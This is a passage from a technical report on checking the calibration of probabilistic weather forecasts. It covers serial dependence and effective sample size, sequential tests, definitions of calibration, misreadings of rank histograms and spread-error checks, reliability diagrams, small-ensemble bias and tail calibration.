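variance = [p(1 − p)/n] × [1 + 2(r₁ + r₂ + …)]

The effective sample size is n divided by the second bracket. It is the number of independent cases that would give the same chance variation.

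Pinson and colleagues simulated 1,000 series of 400 cases from calibrated forecasts. In one experiment, neighbouring PIT values, converted to a normal scale, had a correlation of 0.74, which decayed exponentially with distance. At level 0.5, this correlation makes the variance of the observed frequency about 4.8 times as large, so 400 cases are worth about 83 independent ones and the standard deviation is 5.5 points instead of 2.5. Consistency bars that assumed independence should have contained the observed frequency 90% of the time, but at the 19 levels tested they contained it only 54% to 67% of the time. With a stronger, periodic correlation, they contained it 45% to 60% of the time. A forecaster who used those bars to test a single level would therefore have rejected calibrated forecasts 33% to 55% of the time, instead of the intended 10%.

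Correlation between places can reduce the effective sample size even more. If the records at n stations on one day all have correlation r with each other, the second bracket becomes 1 + (n − 1)r. With r = 0.1, 100 stations give as much information as about nine independent ones, and no number of stations can give more than ten would.

### Block resampling and its alternatives

Block resampling estimates chance variation without a formula for the dependence between cases. The method cuts the archive into blocks of consecutive cases, draws blocks at random with replacement until the new series is as long as the original, and recalculates the curve. After many repetitions, the spread of the recalculated curves shows the uncertainty of the original. Drawing whole blocks preserves the dependence between neighbouring days, and keeping all of a day's stations or grid points together preserves the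 dependence between places.

The blocks must be longer than the dependence lasts, or the bands will be too narrow, but short enough that the data contain many of them. Cutting 90 days into 30-day blocks gives only three, which is too few to estimate the variation reliably.

Pinson and colleagues keep the series whole. They convert the PIT values to a normal scale, estimate how strongly the series fluctuates at each frequency, and generate random series with the same correlations. With reasonable settings, 90% bars from these series contained the observed frequency 87% to 91% of the time. The method treats one location at a time, so it doesn't account for correlation between locations.

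They applied it to 42-hour forecasts of wind power in western Denmark over three periods of 600, 600 and 800 forecasts. In the first period, the curve was far enough from the diagonal for a reader to call the forecasts unreliable, but all the points were within the bars. In the second, the quantiles from 0.1 to 0.55 were outside the bars. The third period had the most forecasts but the widest bars, because its PIT values were more strongly correlated.

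All these methods assume that the dependence and the forecast errors stay much the same throughout the archive. Bröcker and Ben Bouallègue (2020), in *Stratified rank histograms for ensemble forecast verification under serial dependence*, point out that cycles are harmless if they are much shorter than the archive. Daily cycles usually are, but the seasonal cycle often isn't, so the two researchers used only winter data in their tests. A warming trend that shifts the ensemble members and the outcome equally leaves the ranks unchanged. But if the errors change over the years, past calibration is a poor guide to future calibration, and no resampling scheme can fix that.

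### Checking while the data accumulate

The p-value of an ordinary test is valid only if the forecaster fixes the sample size in advance. Arnold and colleagues describe a forecaster who updates a model and plans to test its calibration after a year. If she looks after six months, sees a strong bias and tests for it, the p-value is invalid because the data determined when she stopped. If she waits, the bias may reverse in the second half and leave the PIT values for the whole year looking uniform.

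Their sequential test works like a series of bets against calibration. Suppose a forecaster starts with one unit of capital and suspects that the forecasts are too narrow. For each new case, she multiplies her capital by 1.5 if the PIT value is in the lowest or highest quarter of the scale, and by 0.5 otherwise. If the forecasts are calibrated, both multipliers are equally likely and their average is 1, so she can't expect to gain. The probability that her capital ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, however long she continues. She can therefore check after every case and reject calibration at the 5% level as soon as her capital reaches 20.

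If the forecasts have half the right spread, about 74% of PIT values fall in the outer quarters. A bettor who backs those quarters can then typically grow her capital by about 12% per case, reaching 20 times her starting capital after roughly 26 cases.

In practice the forecaster doesn't know the error beforehand, so Arnold and colleagues learn the bets from earlier PIT values. They keep part of the capital out of each bet, because a single bad bet could otherwise permanently wipe it out. For longer lead times, where neighbouring PIT values may be dependent, they build separate bets from every second or every third case.

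In simulated sets of 360 independent cases, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected bias more often than the bets did, and the bets detected a wrong spread more often. But if the forecaster looks only at the final capital instead of stopping when it reaches the threshold, the bets detect errors less often than ordinary tests do.

### When every residual is significant

A global quarter-degree grid has about a million points. If they were independent, the observed frequency at level 0.5 would have a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points for a single day, and a residual of 0.2 percentage points would be four standard deviations from zero. Neighbouring points are strongly correlated, so the effective sample is far smaller, but tiny residuals can still be statistically significant over a long archive.

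No real forecast is exactly calibrated, so a calibration test with enough data will reject it, however small the miscalibration. *Uniform calibration tests for forecasting systems with small lead time* (Bröcker, 2022) gives a test based on the largest cumulative deviation from calibration, and proves that the probability of rejection approaches one for any miscalibration the test covers as the number of cases grows. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues, 2022) proves that cumulative measures can distinguish any miscalibrated distribution from a calibrated one with enough data, whereas chance variation can keep calibration errors based on narrow bins above zero even for perfectly calibrated forecasts.

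The size of the error therefore matters too. In the normal model of the previous section, a residual of one point at level 0.5 corresponds to a bias of 0.025 standard deviations. If the forecast errors have a standard deviation of 2 °C, the bias is 0.05 °C, which hardly any user would notice. A residual of one point at level 0.9 corresponds to a spread that is wrong by about 4%. At level 0.01, however, a residual of +1 point means that extremely low outcomes happen twice as often as forecast, which could matter a great deal to someone insuring crops against frost.

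In a small sample, a harmful error may not be statistically significant. If forecasts have 80% of the right spread, the true residual at level 0.9 is −5.3 points, but with 100 independent cases the observed residual would fall inside a pointwise 95% band more than 60% of the time. Pinson and colleagues caution that a curve inside its consistency bars shows only that there isn't enough evidence to reject reliability, not that the forecasts are reliable.

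Forecasters can judge a residual by deciding beforehand how large an error would matter and then putting a confidence interval around the observed residual. If residuals up to one percentage point are acceptable, an interval from 0.1 to 0.3 points shows a real error that is too small to matter. An interval from −8 to +6 points includes zero, but it also includes errors large enough to matter, so the forecaster needs more cases.

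## Can a forecast pass the check and still be wrong?

Even with an unlimited number of cases, a calibration curve that follows the 1:1 line does not prove that the forecasts are correct. Correct forecasts follow the line, but so do some incorrect ones, because errors in different cases can cancel when a check pools them.

### Four forecasters with flat histograms

Gneiting and colleagues designed their simulation to show that a forecast can pass the check and still be wrong. Each day's outcome is drawn from N(μ, 1), a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1, and μ changes from day to day. The simulation compares four forecasters. The ideal forecaster issues N(μ, 1), and the climatological forecaster always issues N(0, 2). The unfocused forecaster mixes N(μ, 1) with a copy shifted one unit up or down. The fourth is Hamill's forecaster.

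Hamill's forecaster, based on an example in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, assigns each day's forecast at random to one of three students. One student's forecasts are centred half a unit too high, another's are centred half a unit too low, and the third's are centred correctly but have a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 1.

Hamill's forecaster never issues a correct distribution, and neither does the unfocused one. All four PIT histograms were nevertheless essentially flat, and all four sets of intervals had close to the right coverage:

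| Forecaster | Marginal calibration plot | Coverage of 50% interval | Coverage of 90% interval | Average width of 90% interval | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Passes | 51.2% | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Climatological | Passes | 51.3% | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |
| Unfocused | Fails | 50.1% | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Hamill's | Fails | 50.9% | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |

The marginal calibration plot reveals the errors of the unfocused forecaster and Hamill's forecaster because those errors make their pooled forecasts more spread out than the outcomes. Over all days, the outcomes have a variance of 2, while the pooled forecast distributions have variances of 2.5 and 2.4, respectively.

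The ideal and climatological forecasters are both calibrated, so the plot can't separate them, but the interval widths and the CRPS can. The CRPS ranks the climatological forecaster last, behind two forecasters whose distributions are wrong every day, because those two have imperfect information about μ and the climatological forecaster has none. A good score is therefore not evidence of calibration, and a calibrated forecast can score poorly.

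### How the errors cancel

For Hamill's forecaster, the cancellation is easy to calculate. The table gives the share of outcomes at or below each forecast quantile for each student and for all days together:

| Nominal level | Too high | Too low | Too wide | All days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.7% | 3.7% | 4.8% | 10.1% |
| 0.25 | 43.1% | 12.0% | 19.0% | 24.7% |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 30.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
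| 0.75 | 88.0% | 56.9% | 81.0% | 75.3% |
| 0.9 | 96.3% | 78.3% | 95.2% | 89.9% |

Too many outcomes fall in the tails of the two biased students' forecasts, with an average of 12.7% at or below the 0.1-quantile. Too few fall in the tails of the third student's wide forecasts, and the two errors almost cancel. Gneiting and colleagues show that the pooled residual is never larger than 0.32 percentage points. By the formula in the previous section, it would take more than 80,000 independent cases for the residual at level 0.25 to reach two standard deviations.

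The pooled check requires only that the chance of an outcome at or below the p-quantile averages p over all cases. A forecaster whose distributions are too sharp on the whole can meet this requirement. Suppose outcomes are normal with mean 0, and their standard deviation is 1 on half the days (volatile) and 0.25 on the other half (calm). On volatile days the forecaster issues an equal mixture of two normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviations 1 and 0.5. On calm days the forecaster issues the same mixture shrunk to half its width.

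The forecast 0.1-quantile is then −0.95 on volatile days, and 17% of outcomes fall at or below it. On calm days the quantile is −0.475, and 3% of outcomes fall at or below it. The average of the two shares is 10%, and at every other level the average also matches the forecast probability. But the forecast variance averages 0.39 over the two kinds of day, while the true variance averages 0.53. Gneiting and colleagues use a general version of this construction to show that the sharpest forecaster with uniform PIT values need not be the ideal one.

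### Stronger definitions of calibration

Errors can't cancel between cases that a check keeps apart, so a definition becomes stronger as it compares forecasts with outcomes in narrower groups of cases. Gneiting and Resin worked out which definitions imply which others, and Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, extended the ordering. These are the main definitions, from weak to strong:

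| Definition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Probabilistic calibration | Over all cases, the PIT values are uniform |
| Marginal calibration | For every y, the average of F(y) equals the share of outcomes at or below y |
| Quantile calibration | Among cases with the same p-quantile, a share p of outcomes falls at or below it |
| Threshold calibration | Among cases with the same value of F(y), that share of outcomes falls at or below y |
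| Auto-calibration | Among cases with the same forecast distribution F, the outcomes follow F |

Auto-calibration is the strict definition that Talagrand and colleagues gave for a reliable system, and it implies all the other definitions. The climatological forecaster satisfies it because it always issues the same distribution and the outcomes follow that distribution.

Threshold calibration implies marginal calibration, because averaging over the groups gives the pooled statement. If the forecast distributions are continuous and strictly increasing over the same range of values, quantile calibration implies probabilistic calibration for the same reason. If there are also only countably many different forecast distributions, quantile and threshold calibration are equivalent, so each implies both marginal and probabilistic calibration.

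These links may not hold when the distributions have jumps, as they do for rainfall or raw ensembles. Resin and colleagues construct a forecast with three possible outcomes that is quantile calibrated but neither probabilistically nor marginally calibrated. Another of their examples is threshold calibrated but not probabilistically calibrated.

A small example from Gneiting and Resin, restated here as temperatures, shows that passing both pooled checks does not guarantee auto-calibration. A forecaster issues one of three forecasts, each on a third of days, and spreads the probability evenly within each range:

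| | 10–15 °C | 15–20 °C | 20–25 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Outcomes after A | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Forecast B | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Outcomes after B | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Forecast C | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Outcomes after C | 40% | 10% | 50% |

Each range has an average forecast probability of one third and contains one third of the outcomes, so the marginal plot is flat. The share of PIT values at or below 0.25 is 25% after forecast A, 10% after B and 40% after C, an average of 25%. The share at or below 0.5 is 50% after all three, and the shares at or below 0.75 are 60%, 90% and 75%, an average of 75%. The calibration curve is straight between these levels, so it lies exactly on the 1:1 line.

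However, all three forecasts are wrong. Forecast A gives 15–20 °C a 25% chance, but such temperatures follow it only 10% of the time. Checking single events would find the fault. For example, Forecast A gives a 62.5% chance of a temperature at or below 17.5 °C, but such temperatures follow it only 55% of the time.

Checking every threshold in this way is still weaker than auto-calibration. In another example, Resin and colleagues use six equally common forecasts for three ordered outcomes. Three of the six give the highest outcome a 20% chance, but it happens 10%, 20% and 30% of the time after them, respectively. Across these three forecasts, it therefore happens 20% of the time, matching the forecast probability. The other probabilities average out in the same way, so the forecasts are threshold calibrated even though all six distributions are wrong.

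Auto-calibration is very difficult, if not impossible, to check for a quantity such as temperature, according to Resin and colleagues, because the exact forecast distribution rarely recurs. For a yes-or-no event, the forecast is a single probability, which does recur, and probabilistic, threshold and auto-calibration are equivalent. Conditional checks therefore usually take one event at a time.

An ensemble drawn from the correct distribution still fails auto-calibration if forecasters use the share of members predicting an event as its probability. Suppose an event has a 30% chance every day and ten members are drawn independently from the correct distribution. On about 3% of days no member predicts the event, so its forecast probability is zero, but it still happens on 30% of those days. Resin and colleagues point out that this applies to any forecast made by sampling, including the output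 of generative neural networks. The forecast is still marginally calibrated because its probabilities are correct when averaged over all days.

Grouping cases can also make a correct forecast look wrong. The ideal forecaster in the 2007 simulation always issues a variance of 1, but the outcomes have a variance of 2 because their mean, μ, also varies from day to day. Someone who grouped the forecasts by variance and compared the forecast variance with the variance of the outcomes would conclude that the ideal forecaster was overconfident. The valid comparison is with the variance of the errors around each day's forecast mean, which is 1.

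### Why a U shape need not mean too little spread

Forecasters usually read a U-shaped histogram as a sign that the ensemble is too narrow. *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) describes how it can also come from conditional bias, which is bias that differs between types of case. Suppose a forecaster's distributions have the right width but are one standard deviation too warm on half the days and one too cold on the other half. The average error is zero, but 20% of outcomes fall in the lowest tenth of the forecast distribution and 20% in the highest.

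An unbiased forecaster with about two thirds of the right spread would get the same shares. Widening the spread by 41% to match the typical error lowers the share in each outer tenth to 10.5% and makes the histogram look nearly flat, but every forecast is then both biased and too wide. If the bias depends on something observable, such as snow on the ground, correcting it would have given calibrated forecasts without any extra spread.

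Noise in the observations can also produce a U shape. Suppose an ensemble correctly describes the true temperature with a spread of 1 °C, and the thermometer has random errors with a standard deviation of 1 °C. About 18% of readings then fall in each outer tenth of the forecast distribution. For a longer-range forecast with a spread of 3 °C, the same thermometer puts only about 11% there. Ignoring the noise would make the ensemble's calibration seem to improve with lead time. The noise can also hide an error. In the 1 °C case, an ensemble whose spread is 41% too wide for the true temperature would have a flat histogram when checked against this thermometer.

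Hamill also notes that each variable can have a flat histogram while combinations of variables do not. Suppose the temperatures of two towns each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, but the ensemble treats them as independent. The forecasts for each town are calibrated, but the ensemble is too wide for the difference between the towns and too narrow for their average. Only 0.2% of the differences fall in the lowest tenth of their forecast distribution, compared with 17% of the averages.

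### Spread that matches the error for the wrong reason

*Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025), by two researchers at Canada's environment ministry, argues that forecasters often misread the width of their ensembles. It compares the ensemble with the outcomes over many cases at one place and lead time. Up to means, variances and correlations, a reliable ensemble must meet three conditions:

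1. The members and the outcomes have the same long-run mean.
2. They have the same long-run variance.
3. Any two members are as strongly correlated with each other as a member is with the outcome.

The usual comparison of spread with error combines all three. For a large ensemble, subtracting the mean squared error of the ensemble mean from the average ensemble variance gives

−(bias)² + (V_member − V_outcome) − 2(C_members − C_outcome)

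Here V is the long-run variance, C_members is the covariance between two members, and C_outcome is the covariance between a member and the outcome. Every term is zero for a reliable ensemble, but the sum can also be zero when the terms offset each other.

In one experiment, the outcomes had variance 1 and the ensemble members had variance 4, so the second term was +3. The covariance was 3.3 between members and 1.8 between members and outcomes, which made the last term −3. The two terms cancelled, so the spread matched the error, and the rank histogram was flat.

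But the ensemble exaggerates every departure from normal conditions. In a very large ensemble with these covariances, on days when the ensemble mean is 2 units above normal, the members have a standard deviation of 0.84 around that mean. The outcomes on those days average 1.09 units above normal, with a standard deviation of 0.13. A calibrated forecast would therefore have about one sixth of the spread that passed the usual checks. The marginal calibration plot would reveal the problem, because the forecasts give an average probability of about 21% to the range containing the top 5% of outcomes.

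A companion experiment gives the members too little long-run variance, 0.6 instead of 1. The spread again matches the error and the rank histogram is again flat, but now the outcomes fall among the most extreme members whenever the ensemble mean is far from normal. The reliability diagrams show that the ensemble predicts unusually high values too seldom. The paper repeats the test with members that have between a quarter and four times the right long-run standard deviation, and with different correlations between members. Whenever the variance and covariance terms in the formula cancel, the ensemble passes the spread-error check, the rank histogram and the reliability part of the CRPS, but only the ensemble with the right variance and correlation is reliable.

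The paper also finds this pattern in a real system, Canada's 20-member global ensemble. It uses five-day forecasts of the temperature at 925 hPa (a pressure level roughly 750 metres up) over two summer months. In the south-eastern United States, the forecasts varied substantially more than the analyses, which are the weather service's best estimates of the actual conditions. With the mean bias at each grid point removed, spread matched error and the rank histogram was roughly flat, but the ensemble still predicted temperatures above the 95th percentile too often. Because this example covers only one variable, region and season, it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

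### An ensemble that looks too narrow but must shrink

The same excess of long-run variance can produce a U shape. In the paper's main case, the members again have variance 4 and the outcomes variance 1, but all the correlations are 0.9. The ensemble mean's error is larger than the spread, so the standard remedy is to increase the spread, for example by adding random noise to every member.

Halving every member's departure from the long-run mean works better, because the original departures were twice too large. The table compares the two remedies for a very large ensemble:

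| | Original | Members halved | Noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run variance of members (outcomes: 1) | 4 | 1 | 4.6 |
| Ensemble spread | 0.63 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Root-mean-square error of ensemble mean | 1.00 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Outcomes at or below the 0.1-quantile | 21% | 10% | 10% |
| Correlation between members | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Correlation between member and outcome | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

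Adding noise to the ensemble and halving each member's value both flatten the rank histogram and make the spread equal the error. But the noisy ensemble's forecasts are three times as wide as they need to be, and its long-run variance is even further from the truth. Halving the values halves the spread, which is still enough to cover the error because the error falls by more than two thirds.

The paper then calculates how the spread would have to change for calibration across many combinations of variance and correlation. When spread exceeds error, the spread always has to decrease, as the label "over-dispersed" suggests. When spread is smaller than error, the spread may have to increase or decrease. The label "under-dispersed" is reliable only if the members have the right long-run variance, or have too little of it and are more strongly correlated with each other than with the outcomes.

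Whether the original ensemble counts as under-dispersed depends on the definition. It does under the usual one, which this report uses, because its spread is too small for the errors its mean makes. The meteorologist Daniel Wilks, who analysed the same case earlier, called it under-dispersed for this reason. The 2025 paper rejects the label because it suggests the wrong repair. The two analyses agree on the numbers, and under either definition a forecaster should check the long-run variance before adding spread.

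Marzban and colleagues, who had introduced this case, went through a similar dispute. An early version of their paper recommended abandoning the rank histogram because correlations between the members made it misleading about long-run variance, but they withdrew that recommendation after Wilks showed that the histogram still measures ensemble dispersion correctly. They now recommend using it together with a plot of the difference between the long-run quantiles of the forecasts and observations. This plot is similar to the marginal calibration plot but uses quantiles instead of probabilities.

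### Three numbers instead of one

*Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* proposes replacing the single comparison of spread and error with three statistics, calculated separately for each location and lead time:

- the mean bias, which is the members' long-run mean minus that of the outcomes;
- the variance bias, which is the members' long-run variance minus that of the outcomes;
- the predictability bias, which is the correlation between members minus the correlation between a member and the outcome.

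The paper calls this the mean-variance-predictability decomposition. For the original ensemble in the table, the three values are 0, +3 and 0, so its only fault is exaggerated variability. After noise is added, they are 0, +3.6 and −0.06, so this remedy made the forecast worse. If the outcomes are noisy observations, one first subtracts the variance of the observation errors from the observed variance, which requires a good estimate of those errors.

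A negative predictability bias means that the ensemble predicts the real atmosphere better than it predicts its own members. In a related pattern, which climate researchers call the signal-to-noise paradox, the ensemble mean correlates more strongly with observations than with individual members. Roberts and Vitart (2024), in *Ensemble reliability and the signal-to-noise paradox in ECMWF subseasonal forecasts*, derive a formula that connects the size of this paradox to the spread-error ratio.

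The decomposition assumes that the biases stay constant over the evaluation period, and it uses only means, variances and correlations. A forecaster whose distributions have the right variance but tails that are too thin would score zero on all three statistics. So would a forecaster who knows μ but issues N(μ, 0.5) on half the days and N(μ, 1.5) on the others, when the correct distribution is always N(μ, 1). The ordinary calibration curve would show an error in the second case, with a residual of +2 percentage points at level 0.1. Testing whether wider forecasts tend to have larger errors requires comparing spread with error case by case. Rupp, Spaeth and Birner (2026), in *A spread-versus-error framework to reliably quantify the potential for subseasonal windows*, propose a way to do this for forecasts several weeks ahead.

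## How is calibration checked for one event at a time?

To check calibration for one event, forecasters reduce each forecast distribution to a single probability. They choose a threshold y, such as 0 °C for frost, and take F(y), the forecast probability that the temperature will be at or below y. They then group the days by this probability and count how often frost occurred in each group. The forecasts are calibrated for frost if the observed frequency in each group matches the forecast probability. Because each group is checked separately, errors on days with a 30% forecast can't cancel errors on days with a 70% forecast, as they could if all the days were pooled.

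### Fixing the threshold or the level

The frost check uses the same threshold every day, so the forecast probability varies, perhaps from 60% in January to 1% in May, whereas the calibration curve uses a fixed nominal level and a threshold that changes from day to day.

If every forecast has the same fault, both checks give the same curve. Suppose each forecast is normal, with a mean that is b correct standard deviations too high and a standard deviation s times the correct one. When F(y) = p, the threshold y is b + s·Φ⁻¹(p) correct standard deviations above the correct mean. The event's true probability is therefore Φ(b + s·Φ⁻¹(p)), which is also the formula for the calibration curve.

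The curves differ when the fault varies between cases. If forecasts have the right width but are one standard deviation too warm in winter and one too cold in summer, the calibration curve makes them look too narrow. The frost check depends almost entirely on winter days, so it reveals the warm bias, with frost following a 10% forecast 39% of the time. But it doesn't test forecasts of summer heat, which need their own threshold.

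### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram groups forecasts by probability and plots how often the event happened in each group against the forecast probability. MetEd's *Ensembles Lessons*, a training resource for weather forecasters, explains how to read the diagram with a hypothetical ensemble whose curve is mostly below the 1:1 line. Events forecast at 70% happened only 40% of the time, so forecasters should lower the ensemble's probability. Events that no member predicted happened 3% of the time, and events that every member predicted happened 86% of the time.

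A curve flatter than the 1:1 line means the probabilities are too extreme, and a steeper one means they are too close to the event's overall frequency. The diagram usually comes with a bar chart of the number of forecasts at each probability. The bar chart matters most for rare events, because nearly all their forecast probabilities are close to zero and the points further right may represent only a few cases.

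### Choosing the bins

If the forecast probability is the fraction of ensemble members that predict the event, a ten-member ensemble can give only 11 probabilities, and the cases can be grouped by those values. A fitted distribution can give any probability, so forecasters usually sort the probabilities into bins, and the choice of bins is arbitrary.

In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) compared reliability diagrams for 86 daily forecasts of the probability of rain at Niamey, Niger, from July to September 2016. When the probabilities came from a fitted distribution, diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins looked drastically different. With ten bins, each bin contains about nine forecasts on average, so one more wet day raises the observed frequency in a typical bin by about 11 percentage points.

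Their remedy is isotonic regression, which assumes only that the event's frequency never falls as its forecast probability rises. The data then determine the bins, through a procedure called the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm:

1. Sort the cases by forecast probability and treat each one as its own group, with frequency 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.
2. Wherever a group has a higher frequency than the next group up, merge the two and recalculate the frequency.
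3. Repeat until the frequencies never decrease.

Here is the result for eight made-up forecasts:

| Forecast probability | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happened | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fitted frequency | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

The event at 0.2 and the non-event at 0.3 are out of order, so the algorithm merges them into a group with an event frequency of 1/2. This is higher than the frequency of 0 at 0.4, so the algorithm merges all three. At Niamey, it merged the ECMWF ensemble's forecasts between 17% and 38% into one group and those between 40% and 81% into another. It rained after 12.5% of the forecasts in the first group and 48.1% of those in the second.

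The fit also gives a measure of miscalibration. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. The eight forecasts score 0.200, and the fitted frequencies score 0.146, so the miscalibration is 0.054. No other non-decreasing adjustment of the forecasts would score lower on these cases. Always forecasting the overall frequency, 50%, would score 0.250. The fitted frequencies improve on this by 0.104, which measures how well the forecasts separate events from non-events.

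The fitted curve follows chance variation too, so even perfect forecasts usually have some miscalibration by this measure. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore add consistency bands to the diagram, which rely on the cases being independent or at least exchangeable. Halving the error in the fitted curve requires about eight times as many cases if the forecasts can take any probability, but only four times as many if they take a few distinct values.

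The assumption that observed frequencies never fall as the forecast probability rises can be wrong. For a forecaster who predicts frost mostly on warm days, the algorithm would merge nearly everything into a flat line at the overall frequency. The diagram would show that the forecasts have no value as issued, but not that they would be useful if reversed.

### Conditional exceedance probabilities

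A conditional check can also fix the level, as the calibration curve does, and then group cases by the value of the forecast quantile. Mason, Galpin and colleagues (2007), in *Conditional Exceedance Probabilities*, estimate the probability that the outcome exceeds the k-th smallest ensemble member, xₖ, given that member's value:

P(outcome > xₖ | xₖ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₀ − β₁xₖ))

If the forecasts are calibrated, the slope β₁ should be zero. For example, the outcome should exceed the forecast median half the time, whether that median is wet or dry.

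They applied this to a 24-member climate model ensemble that simulated East African rainfall from 1951 to 2000. Both October–December and March–May had roughly flat rank histograms, and neither failed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. In October–December, the ensemble median had a correlation of 0.72 with observed rainfall, and its slope was not significantly different from zero. In March–May, the correlation was only 0.14, and 22 of the 24 members had slopes significantly different from zero at the 10% level. Observed March–May rainfall was less likely to exceed the simulated amount when the simulated season was wetter, almost as if the simulations had been assigned to years at random.

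Bröcker, Siegert and Kantz later pointed out that the slope is negative even for a perfectly reliable ensemble. If chance makes xₖ too high, the outcome is less likely to exceed it, so high values of xₖ go with low exceedance probabilities. Mason, Tippett and colleagues (2011), in *Reply*, accepted this and proposed splitting the ensemble at random into two halves. One half supplies the quantile that the outcome must exceed, and the other supplies the quantile used to predict how often this happens. The chance errors in the two halves are independent, so the curves became flat when they simulated a reliable ensemble. But each quantile is then estimated from only half the members.

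### Why small ensembles look overconfident

Reliability diagrams have a similar problem. Suppose a reliable ensemble has ten members, and the event's true probability is spread evenly from 0 to 1 over the cases. To find how often the event happens when j members predict it, we can draw twelve random numbers between 0 and 1. One is the true probability, ten represent the members and one represents the outcome. A member predicts the event if its number is below the true probability, and the event happens if the outcome's number is below the true probability.

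The true probability and the ten members divide the scale into twelve gaps. The outcome is equally likely to fall in any of them, by the same argument that gave k/(M + 1) for ranks. If j members predict the event, j + 1 of the gaps are below the true probability, so the event happens in (j + 1)/12 of such cases:

| Members predicting the event | Forecast probability | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|
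| 0 | 0% | 1/12 = 8.3% |
| 2 | 20% | 3/12 = 25% |
| 5 | 50% | 6/12 = 50% |
| 8 | 80% | 9/12 = 75% |
| 10 | 100% | 11/12 = 91.7% |

These points lie on a line with slope 10/12, or 0.83, so the ensemble looks overconfident even though its members and the outcome come from the same distribution. With 50 members the slope would be 50/52, or 0.96.

Spaeth and Roberts derived the slope in April 2026 without assuming how the true probabilities are distributed. Richardson had shown the flattening in 2001, but his formulas required a particular family of distributions. Write the share of members predicting the event as p = π + ε, where π is the true probability and ε is the sampling error. The slope of a straight line fitted to the outcomes is their covariance with p divided by the variance of p. Since ε is uncorrelated with both π and the outcome, this gives

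slope = Var(π) / [Var(π) + Var(ε)]

where Var(ε) is the average of π(1 − π)/M. When many members predict the event, its true probability may be high, or chance may have raised the count. The cases where chance raised the count pull the observed frequency down.

The slope is lower if the true probabilities vary little from case to case. The table compares the evenly spread probabilities with an event whose true probability is 20% in half the cases and 40% in the others:

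| Members | Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Either 20% or 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

In practice π is unknown, but the ensemble alone is enough to estimate the slope that a reliable system would have:

expected slope = 1 − [average of p(1 − p)/(M − 1)] / Var(p)

The forecaster compares the observed slope with this expected slope instead of 1. Spaeth and Roberts did this for ECMWF forecasts of weekly mean temperature four weeks ahead, using ten members and start dates from January to April in 2005–2024. They divided temperatures into three equally likely categories. The observed slope was 0.128 for the middle category, where the expected slope was also 0.128, and 0.592 for the warmest, where the expected slope was 0.586. Comparing the observed slopes with 1 would have suggested serious faults.

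The middle category had the lower slope because its true probability varies less. When the forecast distribution shifts warmer, probability moves from the cold category to the warm one, and the middle category's probability changes little. In a simulation where only the width of the distribution varied, the middle category had the highest slope.

A flattened diagram means different things to developers and users. If the slope matches its expected value, developers have no evidence of a fault in the model, although a small ensemble also makes real faults harder to detect. For users, the issued probabilities are still too extreme. In the ECMWF example, 90% of the ten-member forecasts gave the middle category a probability between 10% and 60%, but the corresponding observed frequencies ranged only from 27% to 34%. In a smaller set of forecasts with 100 members, the probabilities ranged from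 19% to 41% and the frequencies from 23% to 36%.

The same bias affects comparisons of spread and error when forecasters group cases by spread. Leutbecher found that several ensembles had too much variance when their spread was large and too little when it was small, but the number of members could partly explain this. In the ECMWF forecasts, the slope of squared error against ensemble variance differed significantly from its expected value over only about 15% of the globe.

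### Why grouping by outcome misleads

Grouping cases by what happened, instead of by what was forecast, can make even perfectly calibrated forecasts look biased. Suppose forecasters correctly give rain an 80% chance on 50 days and a 20% chance on another 50. It rains on 40 of the first 50 days and 10 of the others. The average forecast probability was 68% on the 50 wet days, which looks like underprediction, and 32% on the 50 dry days, which looks like overprediction.

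The same happens with full distributions. In the simulation where μ is drawn from N(0, 1) and the outcome from N(μ, 1), the perfect forecasts for days when the outcome is 2 have an average centre of 1. On 35% of those days, the outcome is above the forecast 0.9-quantile. Such a high outcome usually requires both a high μ and an upward chance deviation, which no forecaster can predict.

This bias also rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who gave rain a 95% chance every day would look better on the wet days than the perfect forecasters. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that public evaluation often happens only after an extreme event, particularly one that forecasters missed, so always predicting disaster becomes a worthwhile strategy. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that nobody evaluates the false alarms.

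### Tail calibration

Forecasters still need to know whether their forecasts of extreme outcomes are reliable. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, solve the selection problem by applying the same cut to the forecasts as to the outcomes. For a high threshold t, they check two things:

- **Occurrence:** the number of outcomes above t, divided by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t over all cases, should be close to 1.
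- **Severity:** among outcomes above t, the values z = [F(y) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)] should be uniform.

The value z is the PIT value for the part of the forecast above t. For example, if a forecast gives a 4% chance of more than 10 mm of rain and a 1% chance of more than 18 mm, and 18 mm falls, then z = (0.99 − 0.96)/0.04 = 0.75. If the forecasts are correct, outcomes above t are draws from this upper part, so selecting them introduces no bias. A forecast is tail calibrated if both conditions hold more and more closely as t rises towards the highest possible outcome.

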